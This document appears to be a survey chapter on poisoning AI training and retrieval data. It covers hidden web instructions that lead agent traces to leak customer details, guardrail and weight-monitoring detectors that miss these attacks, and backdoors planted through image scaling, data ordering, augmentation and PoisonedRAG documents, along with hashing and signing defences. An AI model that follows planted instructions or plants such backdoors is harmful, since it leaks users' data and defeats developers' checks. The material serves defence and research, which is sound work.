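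The attack starts as prompt injection when the teacher reads the page, and becomes data poisoning when the student learns from the trace. An honest vendor who collects traces this way passes on the poison from the page. The student leaked data only when the same hidden instruction appeared again, so Boisvert and colleagues tested whether the instruction worked without the poisoned training. It worked 17% of the time in customer service and 41% on the web, so the training had made the student much more likely to follow an instruction that already worked sometimes.

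### How off-the-shelf detectors fared

The researchers ran the poisoned traces through four guardrail models released by companies and researchers to flag unsafe content. The table shows the share of traces each model flagged.

| Detector | Provider's traces, web | Provider's traces, customer service | Tampered environment, web | Tampered environment, customer service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
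| AprielGuard | 3.2% | 4.3% | 69.3% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% | 7.8% | 6.6% | 20.8% |

GPT-OSS-Safeguard also flagged about half of the clean customer-service traces. Customers in these tasks routinely give addresses and card details, and the detector reacted to those rather than to the attack. Whether an action is harmful depends on the user's request and what happened earlier in the trace. Sending a customer's details to another system may be what the task requires.

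AprielGuard did much better on web pages with hidden instructions, and raised no false alarms there. Boisvert and colleagues argue that the attack would still work, because more than 370 poisoned examples would remain and they had seen an effect with 225. But the effect had only just appeared at 225, and the next figure they report is for 454, so their results don't show how well an attack with about 370 would work. Their argument is stronger for customer service, where GPT-OSS-Safeguard would leave 158 poisoned traces, since 100 had been enough for a 97% success rate in the earlier test.

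Watch the Weights is a defence that compares a fine-tuned model with its base model and flags unusual activity. It caught every attack on the backdoored base models, but it also flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and all the harmless web tasks. The developer would have to ignore its warnings or stop using the agent.

### Traits carried by generated data

Someone who read the poisoned traces closely could notice the agent sending customer details to an outside server, but data generated by a model may carry an influence that no reader could notice. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they instructed a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes acquired the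 trait anyway, naming cats as its favourite animal and making cat puns.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. They also demonstrated it in the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and Schrodi and colleagues later found it in another open model, Gemma-3-4B-it.

The conditions for the effect are still in dispute. The title of the 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, developers who retrain all of a model's parameters face less risk. Outsiders can't easily check this for the GPT models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service fine-tunes them.

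An attacker could in principle give a teacher model a harmful trait, use it to generate an innocent-looking dataset and offer the dataset to others. The cat experiments show that a trait can pass through unrelated data, but a fondness for cats is very different from a dependable backdoor. A developer could also pass on a trait by accident, by generating data with a model that has an unnoticed flaw. That would be contamination rather than poisoning, but the remedy is similar. Customers can't detect the trait by reading the numbers, so they need to know which model produced them and what instructions it had.

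### Tampering with the files around a model

A supplied model usually comes with other files. These can include a wrapper, which is a program that places the user's question in a prompt and formats the model's answer, and a metadata file, which stores the wrapper's settings. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, showed that a malicious developer can use these two files together to change what users see. The wrapper edits the answer after the model has produced it. Despite the name, this isn't data poisoning as defined here, because the attacker changes neither the training data nor the text the model reads.

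In their demonstration, the wrapper contained a harmless-looking marker, and the metadata contained values computed from that marker and from the wrapper's own code. When the program ran, it recomputed the values and altered the answer only if both matched. Simpler versions that the researchers used for comparison, with the whole condition in one file, also changed the answer, but anyone who inspected that file could easily find the condition. When the condition was split between the two files, inspecting only one of them did not reveal it.

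The attack was run on fifteen language and image-and-text models, both open and closed. Testing so many models adds little evidence of generality, because a program that edits finished answers should work with almost any model. A more serious limit is that the attack needs a secret key, which the published files don't contain. Someone has to supply the key when the system runs, and an attacker who has only uploaded files to a public site may have no way to do that.

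Arif and colleagues propose a program that checks the wrapper and records how it behaves. OWASP similarly advises customers to verify every file a model needs to run, including its settings and code. A customer who checked only the training data and parameters would miss this attack.

### Vetting, contracts and provenance records

Sherman recommends that organisations adapt finance's "know your customer" checks for their suppliers. An organisation would find out who owns the supplier, where it is incorporated and whether a foreign government could influence it. The organisation would then examine the supplier's security, through independent audits where possible, and require the supplier to state what it does to filter out poisoned data.

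An audit helps most against attackers who break into a supplier, because it can find weaknesses such as weak passwords or missing records of who changed files. Ownership checks can reveal a known bad actor, but a careful attacker can set up a respectable-looking company or work for an existing one. Neither check shows whether an honest supplier's own sources were sound.

Contracts can include warranties about where data came from and make the supplier liable for false claims, as OWASP suggests. This gives an established company a reason to be careful, since it has money and a reputation to lose. It does little about a dataset from an anonymous account on a free hosting site, and Sherman acknowledges that many such datasets have obscure origins. Even with a contract, the customer would have to prove that the delivered data caused the harm, which could be difficult if nobody noticed the backdoor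 until months after training.

OWASP recommends keeping provenance records that list each dataset's origin, version, cryptographic hash, any processing steps and who had access, and updating them whenever new training data arrives. If one vendor's labels for a particular source turn out to be poisoned, a customer with good records can find the affected examples, remove them and retrain. Without records, the customer may have to discard all the data or guess which examples to remove.

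OWASP accepts that false or incomplete claims from suppliers limit the value of provenance records. RAND's short guide *Data Provenance* lists checks such as hashes, digital signatures and examination of a document's metadata. Hashes and signatures can show that a file is the one the supplier sent, but a malicious supplier can sign a poisoned file. Even a truthful record may not help with the tampered environments in *Malice in Agentland*, because it would list the websites the teacher visited without showing that one of them contained a hidden instruction.

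Customers can also run some checks without relying on the supplier's word, such as reading a random sample. If 100 of 4,000 traces are poisoned, a sample of 100 has about a 92% chance of including at least one. The reader still has to recognise it. They could realistically spot a trace in which an agent sends private details to an unknown server, but could not spot a problem in a list of numbers generated by a model with a preference for cats. Sampling also fails for pretraining data, where 250 poisoned documents may be hidden among hundreds of millions.

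For preference data, the customer can pay a second, independent contractor to label some of the same comparisons. In the medicine example, a random check of 500 of the 10,000 comparisons would include only seven or eight of the 150 reversed choices. Honest people often disagree about which answer is better, so those few would be easy to overlook. They would stand out more if the customer grouped the disagreements by subject, or had the second contractor relabel all 200 comparisons about the medicine, but that requires knowing which subjects an attacker might choose.

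## Poisoning in transit

Transit poisoning occurs when someone alters data after an honest sender releases it and before the receiver stores it. An attacker may intercept the connection and rewrite the data, or redirect an address so that the receiver connects to the attacker's server. A mirror, a copy of a dataset hosted by a third party, may serve altered files. The download tool may also contain malicious code that swaps items as it saves them.

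*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), a paper on a system for checking datasets and models, covers interception both when a provider uploads data to a host and when a user downloads it. It also covers break-ins at the host or the user's storage, but those attacks belong to the supplier and storage entry points.

An attacker on one developer's network poisons one download, whereas a bad mirror affects everyone who uses it. A compromised download tool could affect even more people, since about three-quarters of the requests that Carlini and colleagues received at the domains they bought appeared to come from a single program, img2dataset. An attacker who intercepts the published list of addresses and captions on its way to the user can change the captions as well as the pictures, whereas buying a domain gives control of only the pictures.

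### Why a resold domain is a different case

Buying an expired domain (the split-view attack) is poisoning at the source, although it resembles redirecting an address. The dishonest party is the sender: the domain's new owner sends a poisoned picture, and nobody interferes with the transfer.

TLS (Transport Layer Security), which most websites use to encrypt their connections, does not protect downloads from a domain that an attacker has bought. A site using TLS must present a certificate showing that it controls its domain name, and the buyer of a domain can get one like anyone else. Carlini and colleagues did this for every domain they bought, using the free issuer Let's Encrypt. Anyone who downloaded from those domains over TLS was securely connected to the new owner instead of the original one. Checking the download against a hash of the original picture would expose a swap, because the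 hash depends on the content and not on who sent it.

Redirection is harder to classify. If an attacker misdirects traffic on only one network, the false server normally can't present a valid certificate, so a download tool that checks certificates will refuse to connect. An attacker who hijacks the domain's address records for everyone can often obtain a valid certificate too, and then encryption no longer stops the attack. This still counts as transit poisoning because the domain's rightful owner is honest.

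### Checking a file step by step

Suppose a publisher releases a file of four records about company earnings. The third gives ACME's net income as $2.5 billion, but a mirror changes the figure to $3.5 billion.

1. The publisher computes a cryptographic hash of each record. A common method, SHA-256, always produces a value of 256 bits, however long the record is.
2. The publisher joins the first two hashes and hashes the result, then does the same with the last two. Hashing those two results together gives a single value, the root. This arrangement is called a Merkle tree.
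3. The publisher signs the root with a private key, which nobody else has, and releases the file, the root and the signature. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.
4. The receiver downloads all three from the mirror and checks the signature on the root. It is valid, because the mirror left the root alone.
5. The receiver recomputes the root from the downloaded records. The altered third record has a different hash, which changes the combined hash for the last two records and therefore the root. The two roots don't match, so the receiver rejects the file.

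The mirror could replace the root with one computed from the altered file. The receiver's calculation would then match, but the signature check would fail, because the mirror can't sign the new root without the publisher's private key. The receiver must get the public key from a source the mirror doesn't control, or the mirror could supply a false key too. Sigstore, a signing system that Gan and Ghodsi build on, deals with this by tying each signature to a verified identity and recording it in a public log.

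*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) applies the same method to a dataset of sound recordings. For each sample *i*, it computes

ℓᵢ = SHA-256(idᵢ ‖ yᵢ ‖ hᵢ(wav) ‖ hᵢ(feat)),

where id is the sample's identifier, *y* is its label, the two *h* values are hashes of the audio file and of the features computed from it, and ‖ means joining values end to end. Flipping one label changes the root, and the training program stops before it loads any data. The tree also makes it cheap to check a single sample, because the number of hashes required grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size. For a million samples, it takes about 20.

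Training programs often combine and shuffle data from several providers, which complicates the check because one batch may contain items from many signed files. Gan and Ghodsi attach a hash to each item and do the calculations on the graphics processors that train the model. For datasets, this was up to 180 times faster than their baseline on an ordinary processor.

One of the methods they use, lattice hashing, adds the items' hashes together. For two sets *S₁* and *S₂* with no items in common,

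LtHash(*S₁*) + LtHash(*S₂*) = LtHash(*S₁* ∪ *S₂*).

A developer can therefore add the hashes when merging two datasets, or subtract a dataset's hash when removing it, without processing every item again.

### What encryption, hashes and signatures establish

Encryption protects the channel while data moves through it. A hash shows that the content hasn't changed since someone computed the hash. A signature shows who vouched for the content. The table compares these protections against several attacks, assuming the receiver has the publisher's real public key.

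| Attack | Encrypted connection | Hash of the original | Publisher's signature on the hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker rewrites data on the network | Prevents it | Reveals it, unless the attacker also replaces the hash | Reveals it |
| A mirror serves an altered file | No help | Reveals it, unless the mirror also replaces the hash | Reveals it |
| A new owner of a listed domain swaps a picture | No help | Reveals it | Reveals it, if the list includes a hash of the picture |
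| A malicious download tool swaps items | No help | Reveals it only if a separate program does the check | Reveals it only if a separate program does the check |
| The original already contained poison | No help | No help | No help |

The last row explains an apparent disagreement about encryption. Sherman recommends encrypting data in motion but argues that encryption and access controls would not adequately prevent training data from being poisoned, which calls for filtering. Encryption prevents someone from rewriting a file on the network, but it does not protect against a file that was poisoned before it was sent.

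A signature protects only the files the publisher signed. Arif and colleagues point out that developers often sign a model's parameters but leave out the wrapper and settings files, which their attack changes. Signing the whole release and checking the signature each time the model runs would prevent that attack. A dataset can have the same gap if its publisher signs the images but not the captions.

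### Hashes that nobody checked

In the survey by Carlini and colleagues, only two of the ten original datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, came with cryptographic hashes of their images. PubFig's maintainers had added theirs in a later version. Neither dataset had an official download program, so people relied on third-party scripts. Only one of the six most popular scripts for each dataset could verify the hashes. The FaceScrub script did so by default, but PubFig users had to run a separate program to check them.

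Two other projects published hashes that did not protect the images against an attacker. LAION-5B's hashes covered the text of each web address and caption, and that text stays the same when a domain's new owner swaps the image. COYO-700M used perceptual hashes, which are designed to tolerate small changes such as resizing, so an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its hash matches the original's.

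The researchers added an option to img2dataset that verifies image hashes, and six datasets have since added such hashes. A hash can only reveal changes made after it was computed. Nobody had saved the original image files for LAION-400M, so its hashes presumably come from later copies. If so, any picture that an attacker replaced before those copies were made would still pass the check.

### The cost of exact matching

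Images on the web change constantly for innocent reasons. A site may crop, resize or recompress an image, or replace it with a sharper version. Each of these edits changes the file's cryptographic hash, even if a person would see the same picture.

Carlini and colleagues found that 175 million images in LAION-400M had changed by April 2022, and 183 million, about 45% of the dataset, by August. They did not have the original files, so they compared numerical summaries of the images' content, which LAION had kept from the 2021 release, with summaries of later downloads. About three-quarters of the dataset's 5.6 million domains hosted at least one changed image. None of the domains the researchers inspected, including the 700 with the most changes, appeared malicious, and many still belonged to their original owners.

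These figures don't show how many images would fail an exact check, because a file can change without affecting the summary. The researchers could count these failures directly for CC-3M, because they had the files that someone downloaded in 2018. Of its 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. An exact check would therefore discard 1.8 million images, or 62% of those still online, and probably almost all of the discarded images would be harmless.

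That is a large loss to accept for protection against an attack that needed only 1,000 replaced images in the LAION-400M experiment. Relaxing the check doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can keep the replacement images within the allowed difference. Datasets that distribute the images themselves, such as MONET, can avoid most of the loss.

Trail of Bits' *Datasig* (2025) describes a tool that uses a method called MinHash to reduce a dataset to a short similarity fingerprint, so that others can compare datasets without access to their contents. This can help trace which version of a dataset a developer used. It is a poor way to find a small attack, because replacing 250 documents among hundreds of millions would probably leave the fingerprint unchanged.

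### Official guidance and standards for signing

In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued the joint guidance *AI Data Security*, with the US National Security Agency (NSA) as lead author. It recommends encrypting data in transit with TLS and using hashes to detect changes during transfer and storage. It also recommends that publishers sign the original data and that anyone who later revises it sign the revision. The agencies favour signature methods designed to withstand quantum computers, which could eventually break some current methods.

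Under the guidance, curators of distributed datasets should attach a hash to every item, and users should discard any item that fails the check. This check would have removed 1.8 million images from CC-3M. Curators should also periodically download the listed items again, review any changes, and remove or flag altered items. They could approve harmless changes and publish new hashes for them, which would recover some of the lost data. But someone would have to review the changes, and LAION-400M had more than 180 million of them.

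The agencies acknowledge that hashes are of little use for text crawled from the open web, because there is no trusted original to compare it with. They suggest accepting an item, such as an image with its caption, only if it appears on many different sites. An attacker would then have to change many sites, though the rule would also exclude accurate information that only one site publishes. Organisations that can't do the necessary checks should avoid web-crawled datasets until better safeguards exist.

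Standards for signing are further along for models than for datasets. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents the Open Source Security Foundation's format for signing models. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's and Google's model-hosting services have adopted it. In April, Google (2025) described datasets as a future extension, and in July a SciPy conference talk, *From Model to Trust* (2025), presented a version that covered them.

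The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose signed labels record the origin of photographs and videos, already has instructions for signing datasets. Under its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a dataset in a single file gets one signed record containing its hash. For a larger collection, a top-level record lists every file with its hash. Text and binary datasets can't hold the record, so it goes in a separate file. The guidance gives no figures on how many publishers sign their datasets.

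A 2026 Internet-Draft by Sharif proposes adding signed statements about the data used to train a model. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and this one has not been adopted as a standard.

### Has anyone altered training data in transit?

There appears to be no confirmed public case of poisoning in transit. Carlini and colleagues looked for real attacks only among domains that had changed hands, and they deliberately excluded interference with network traffic from their study. Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern who sabotaged models at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, but that was an insider attack.

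The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried. An altered download leaves no trace on the publisher's copy, and the receiver will not notice the change without a hash to compare. For years, most of these datasets had no such hashes, and most scripts for the two that had them did not check them.

Attacks on software distribution are much better documented. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier research on attackers who took over expired domains from which websites still loaded code, and used them to spread malware or steal data. Sharif describes a compromised software package, with 97 million downloads a month, that intercepted credentials for AI services in March 2026. Neither case involved changes to training data, but both show that attackers can corrupt a trusted download, which makes a malicious dataset downloader plausible. The frequency of software attacks is still a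 poor guide to how often anyone tampers with data, because stolen credentials are useful immediately, while someone who poisons a dataset has to wait until a developer trains on it and releases the model.

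## Poisoning during storage and preprocessing

The developer stores the incoming data and runs programs that turn it into a training set. An attacker who corrupts the data at this stage works inside the developer's systems, and may be an insider with legitimate access, an intruder, or the author of a software tool the developer has installed. OWASP points out that engineers need real data to train a model, whereas ordinary software teams can usually develop with invented data. Outside software running on the same machines may therefore be able to change the training data.

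The simplest attack is to edit a stored file. A database administrator could change ACME's net income in the developer's copy of the announcement after any checks on the supplier or the download. Comparing the file with a hash saved on arrival would reveal the edit, unless the administrator can replace the hash too. Insiders also know which checks the company runs and can see whether a change has passed them.

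Banerjee and Aarne observe that security tools can flag a change to a program's code, but poisoned data leaves no obvious trace in the finished model. They list insiders among the main threats, alongside hostile states, terrorist groups and AI agents that pursue goals their developers didn't intend.

### What each preprocessing step could corrupt

| Step | Its normal purpose | What an attacker could make it do |
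|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | Separate text from a page's code and repair formatting | Change a figure or delete a "not" |
| Filtering | Discard unsafe or badly written items | Admit planted items, or discard genuine ones that contradict them |
| Deduplicating | Remove repeated copies | Keep the altered copy and delete the original |
| Labelling | Attach a category or score to each item | Reverse the labels on one subject |
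| Resizing | Shrink images to the size the model accepts | Produce a different picture from the one people checked |
| Rewriting | Rephrase text or make varied copies of images | Insert a falsehood or a trigger |
| Ordering | Shuffle the items and group them for training | Present them in a sequence that disrupts learning |

A check made before a preprocessing step cannot detect poison added during that step. Suppose a reviewer approves 10,000 documents and saves their hashes, and a program then rewrites them all, inserting a falsehood into 50. The originals still match their hashes and none of the rewritten versions do, so the hashes cannot show which 50 were poisoned. The developer has to check the output as well, or verify the program that produced it.

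### Images that change when a program shrinks them

Image models usually accept pictures of one fixed size, so a program shrinks larger ones first. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour sampling, copies single pixels at regular intervals and ignores the rest. Shrinking a picture from 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to 100 by 100 this way keeps only 1% of the pixels. An attacker who alters just those pixels can replace the entire image the model receives, while a person looking at the full-size picture may notice nothing.

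Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, used this attack to make commercial image services, including Microsoft Azure's, misclassify pictures. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, then explained which scaling methods are vulnerable. They showed that the share of pixels that affect the result, *r*, has an upper limit:

*r* ≤ (σₕ × σᵥ) / (βₕ × βᵥ).

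Here β is the factor by which the picture shrinks, σ is the width in pixels of the window that the program combines into each new pixel, and h and v stand for horizontal and vertical. In the example, β is 10. Nearest-neighbour sampling has a window one pixel wide, so the share is 1%. Bilinear and bicubic scaling, which are smoother, had windows two and four pixels wide in the OpenCV and TensorFlow versions of the time, so their shares are at most 4% and 16%. Attackers can reduce the share further by supplying a larger picture.

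Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, applied image-scaling attacks to training data. In one scenario, an insider can change the training images but not the training program, and wants to hide the changes from colleagues who look through the images. The researchers used CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and enlarged the images so that the program would have to shrink them. They added a small mark to some training images as the trigger and changed those images' labels to the attacker's chosen class.

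With 5% of the training data poisoned, the backdoor worked almost every time, with or without scaling to hide the mark. Scaling made the poison harder to see, but a careful viewer might still have noticed some odd noise where the mark was hidden, or that the label was wrong. A second version avoided both problems by blending a faint image into many correctly labelled pictures, which left no noticeable trace in the full-size versions even on close inspection.

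Rieck said in a TU Braunschweig announcement (2020) that nobody had reported a real scaling attack. Unsafe scaling is still in use, however. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes pictures that reveal hidden instructions when a program shrinks them. The company used them to extract a user's data through Google's Gemini command-line tool, among other systems. Zeeshan's *Chameleon* (2025) reports an 84.5% success rate for an attack that adjusts the picture based on the model's answers, compared with 32.1% for fixed pictures. Both are prompt injection attacks on finished models, so they don't measure how useful unsafe scaling is for poisoning.

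### Preventing and detecting scaling attacks

Area scaling prevents the attack by averaging every pixel in each block, so an attacker would have to change much more of the picture. The image library Pillow reads a wider window of pixels the more it shrinks the picture, for every method except nearest-neighbour. Quiring and colleagues asked 36 people what they saw in manipulated pictures. The participants always spotted attacks designed for Pillow's bilinear and bicubic scaling. They missed most attacks on OpenCV and TensorFlow when the picture would shrink by a factor of more than five.

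These methods can leave traces of the attack that still cause some misclassification. The researchers also built a filter that removes the traces by replacing each vulnerable pixel with the median of its neighbours. The filter's running time grows with the square of the shrinking factor. This could make it too slow for a live system, but the added time is small compared with the time needed to train a large model.

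Safe scaling stops the attack without revealing that anyone attempted it, so a company that suspects an insider also needs a way to detect altered files. The detectors that Quiring and Rieck tested could not find small hidden marks. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) presents better ones. Because scaling reads pixels at regular intervals, the altered pixels form a regular pattern. A method that searches for this pattern found every attack on a whole image and 90% of those that changed a small area, but it failed against attackers who knew about it and disguised the pattern. Methods that compare neighbouring pixels found at least three-quarters of the small changes and worked better against such attackers, so the researchers recommend using both.

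A simpler precaution is to store the downscaled images and review those. This would make the hidden mark visible without a special detector, although the reviewer would still have to notice it.

### Genuine data in a harmful order

Training programs usually shuffle a dataset, divide it into batches and adjust the model's parameters after each batch to reduce its error. This method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) showed that someone who controls the shuffling can damage a model without altering any of the data.

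They explain why by expanding the parameters after one pass through *N* batches:

θ_{N+1} = θ₁ − η Σⱼ ∇Lⱼ(θ₁) + η² Σⱼ Σ_{k<j} ∇∇Lⱼ(θ₁) ∇Lₖ(θ₁) + …

θ₁ stands for the starting parameters, η for the size of each adjustment, and *Lⱼ* for the model's error on batch *j*. ∇ marks a gradient, and ∇∇ describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. The first sum is the same in any order. The second pairs each batch with the batches before it, so its value depends on the sequence.

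The attacker doesn't need access to the model, because they can train a small substitute on the same batches and use its errors to rank items from easy to hard. The hostile code could be in the operating system, the disk, the storage software or the program that selects the batches.

On CIFAR-10, a normally trained model classified 90.5% of test pictures correctly. Changing the order of whole batches reduced this to between 78% and 80%. Rearranging individual items across batches reduced accuracy to little better than guessing. The best accuracy those models reached, between 26% and 31%, came during the first pass, before the reordering began.

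The weaker attack's effect depended heavily on the setup. It had almost no effect on a model that sorted news articles by topic. On the image datasets, it lowered accuracy by at most about three percentage points when the training program drew new batches on every pass. The researchers tested only small classifiers, so their results are little evidence of how much a malicious ordering of training data could harm an LLM.

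To install a backdoor, the attacker chose genuine images whose combined gradient resembled that of a poisoned batch, which meant repeating some images and omitting others as well as reordering them. For one trigger, the attack succeeded 91% of the time on average when the attacker could see the model's parameters, and at most 68% when they couldn't. For another, the figures were 34% and 18%, while a clean model gave the attacker's answer about 11% of the time by chance.

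Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers should be able to show where the randomness in their training came from. Shuffling programs normally start from a number called a seed. If the developer records the seed in advance, anyone can later recompute the correct order and compare it with what the model received. The developer has to record what the model received as items enter it, because a compromised disk could return a different item from the one the shuffling program requested.

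### Backdoors added by augmentation

Developers of image models often rotate, flip or blend pictures during training to add variety, a practice called augmentation. The code often comes from public libraries that nobody at the company has read. *Augmentation Backdoors* (Rance, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes three malicious augmentation routines that each add a backdoor to a model while leaving the stored dataset clean.

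The simplest attack applies one transformation to some of the pictures and gives them the attacker's label. With a 45-degree rotation as the trigger, the attack succeeded on every rotated CIFAR-10 test picture, and clean accuracy was 94.7%, compared with 94.4% for a model trained without the attack. Turning pictures upside down worked less well on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The attack success rate was 92%, and clean accuracy fell by about three percentage points.

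Anyone who read this routine's code could see it changing labels. The second routine avoids such visible changes by using a neural network to generate new pictures, some of which contain the trigger. The backdoor is in the network's parameters, so the code looks normal. A developer would have to inspect the generated pictures to find it, but these usually go into training without anyone looking at them.

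The third routine adapts the ordering attack. It chooses the augmentation settings, which should be random, so that ordinary pictures with correct labels push the model towards the backdoor. Looking at the pictures would not reveal this attack either.

### Poisoned data or tampered code?

OWASP distinguishes data poisoning from attacks on the code, settings or libraries used to create a model. Preprocessing attacks can fit either category, because an attacker may tamper with a program to corrupt the data it produces. If data poisoning means corrupting what the model learns from, the attacks divide as follows.

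| Attack | What the attacker changes | What the model receives | Type of attack | What to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scaling | Stored pictures | Altered pictures | Data poisoning | The shrunken pictures |
| Ordering, with each item used once | Shuffling code or storage software | Genuine items in a harmful order | Code tampering | The recorded order |
| Ordering, with items repeated or left out | Shuffling code or storage software | Genuine items in false proportions | Both | How often each item appeared |
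| Augmentation that adds a trigger | A library or an image generator | Altered pictures, sometimes with false labels | Both | The augmented pictures and labels |
| Augmentation with chosen settings | A library | Correctly labelled pictures with normal-looking changes | Code tampering | The code and its record of random settings |

Repeating items is arguably poisoning even though every item is genuine, because a dataset's proportions affect what a model learns. An attacker who makes training use one picture 50 times has much the same effect as one who adds 49 copies of it to the stored files.

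### Attacks on filters and automatic labels

Developers often filter text with a quality classifier, a small model trained on examples of good and bad writing. Someone who knows what the classifier accepts can write poisoned text that passes. Banerjee and Aarne describe this in a fictional scenario set in 2028, in which intruders at an AI company study its filters and then fill public code repositories with material designed to get through them. The break-in makes poisoning at the source much easier, even though it changes no data.

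Some poison also gets through filters that nobody has tampered with, as in experiments by Graf and colleagues and by Boisvert and colleagues. An attacker who had studied the filters might get more through, but those experiments don't show how much more.

An insider could also change the filter. Suppose 200 documents in a dataset state ACME's income, and 20 of them contain a planted false figure. If a new rule discards 150 of the genuine documents, 30 genuine and 20 false ones remain, and the false share rises from 10% to 40%. The insider has written nothing false, and the loss of 150 documents from a collection of millions would be easy to miss.

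When a language model writes the labels, one prompt may control how it labels an entire dataset, whereas a dishonest human labeller affects only the items they handle. Adding a sentence to that prompt could reverse every label on a subject. An outsider might do something similar by hiding an instruction in a document the model is labelling, much as hidden instructions corrupted the teacher model's traces in the tampered-environment attack.

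OWASP advises developers to protect detection tools, and the data those tools rely on, from tampering. For systems that train agents, it recommends keeping a version history of prompts, preference data and reward functions, and having different people write, review and deploy changes. An insider would then need a colleague to approve a new filter rule or prompt, although a careless reviewer might approve a rule that looked like routine data cleaning.

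### Separate environments and restricted access

Developers can add noise to training data to try to destroy any triggers planted in it. OWASP warns that this is useless if an attacker can edit the data afterwards. It proposes training the model in a separate environment, closed to the people and programs that collect and prepare the data. Checks inside that environment can catch poison introduced at any earlier stage, including at the supplier and during the developer's own preprocessing.

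This works only if the checks come after the last transformation. If the training environment checks full-size pictures and then shrinks them, a scaling attack will still succeed. The environment also needs trustworthy libraries, because augmentation and ordering happen during training. Separation reduces the number of people and programs the developer has to trust, but a compromised augmentation library will install the same backdoor wherever it runs.

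OWASP recommends least-privilege access within each environment, so that people have only the permissions their work requires. An application engineer, for example, may need to read training data but not change it. The company can also log who changed what and set alerts for unusual activity, such as edits outside office hours. Banerjee and Aarne call for tamper-proof logs, since an administrator could otherwise delete the evidence. Logs are less useful against someone whose job is to edit the data, because a harmful change may look like one of hundreds of legitimate ones.

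### Rebuilding a dataset from its inputs

A developer who keeps the original data, the exact preprocessing code, its settings and its random seeds can rebuild the dataset and compare the two versions. Ideally, a different person would do this on a separate machine. If an insider altered 250 documents after preprocessing, the comparison would find all of them without anyone having to judge whether a document looked suspicious, even in a dataset too large for random sampling to help.

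Rebuilding can't reveal poison that was already in the original data. If both runs use the same compromised library, they may also produce the same poisoned result, so the second run should use software obtained and checked independently.

Model-written labels and text are harder to reproduce, because a language model may give different answers to the same request. The developer can save the first set of answers with their hashes, which would expose later edits. The developer can also have a second model relabel a sample to check the first model's labels.

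## Poisoning through retrieved documents

A false document in a RAG collection can change an answer as soon as the operator indexes it, whereas poisoned training data has no effect until a developer trains on it. The attack does not change the model's parameters, so it also works on a model trained only on clean data.

### How a program chooses the documents

The operator prepares the collection in advance (steps 1 and 2). The other steps happen each time a user asks a question.

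1. A program splits each document into chunks, which are passages of perhaps a hundred words.
2. An embedding model converts every chunk into a vector, a list of numbers. It has learned to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors.
3. When a question arrives, an embedding model converts it into a vector too.
4. A program called the retriever compares the question's vector with those of the chunks and selects the *k* chunks that match best.
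5. The system places those chunks in the prompt with the question, and the LLM writes its answer from them.

For a question *Q* and a chunk *T*, the retriever calculates a score

S(*Q*, *T*) = Sim(f_Q(*Q*), f_T(*T*)),

where f_Q and f_T are the embedding models and Sim is a measure of similarity. One common measure, the dot product, multiplies the matching numbers in two vectors and adds up the results. Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If a question about ACME's income has the vector (0.9, 0.1) and ACME's announcement has (0.8, 0.2), the score is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. A canteen menu with the vector (0.1, 0.9) scores only 0.18.

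The score measures how relevant a document is, not whether it is true. A fake announcement that gives ACME's net income as $3.5 billion covers the same subject as the genuine one, which gives $2.5 billion, so it will rank about as high.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions that a planted document must meet. It must rank among the *k* chunks that enter the prompt (the retrieval condition), and it must then lead the model to the attacker's answer (the generation condition). An attack that meets only one condition almost always fails. When the planted documents were copies of the question, the retriever selected them every time, but the attack worked only 3% of the time because the copies contained no answer. Texts designed only to sway the model worked 2% of the time because the retriever never selected them.

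A large collection gives little protection, because the poisoned share of the prompt matters much more than the poisoned share of the collection. Suppose an attacker adds five documents to a collection of one million. They make up 0.0005% of the collection, but if the retriever selects all five, they make up 100% of the retrieved documents when *k* is 5 and 25% when *k* is 20.

### Five planted passages per question

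Zou and colleagues tested their attack on three collections of between 2.7 and 8.8 million passages, taken from Wikipedia and the wider web. They chose 100 questions for each collection and had GPT-4 pick a wrong answer to each question and write five short passages supporting it. They then added wording close to the question so the retriever would select these passages. The attacker in this test could not query the system or inspect its retriever.

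The attack succeeded on 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three collections with Google's PaLM 2 as the model and *k* set to 5. The lowest success rate among the eight models tested was 88%. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the reply, even if the reply mentioned it only to reject it. When they read the replies themselves, the figures for most models were slightly lower, such as 92% instead of 97% for GPT-4.

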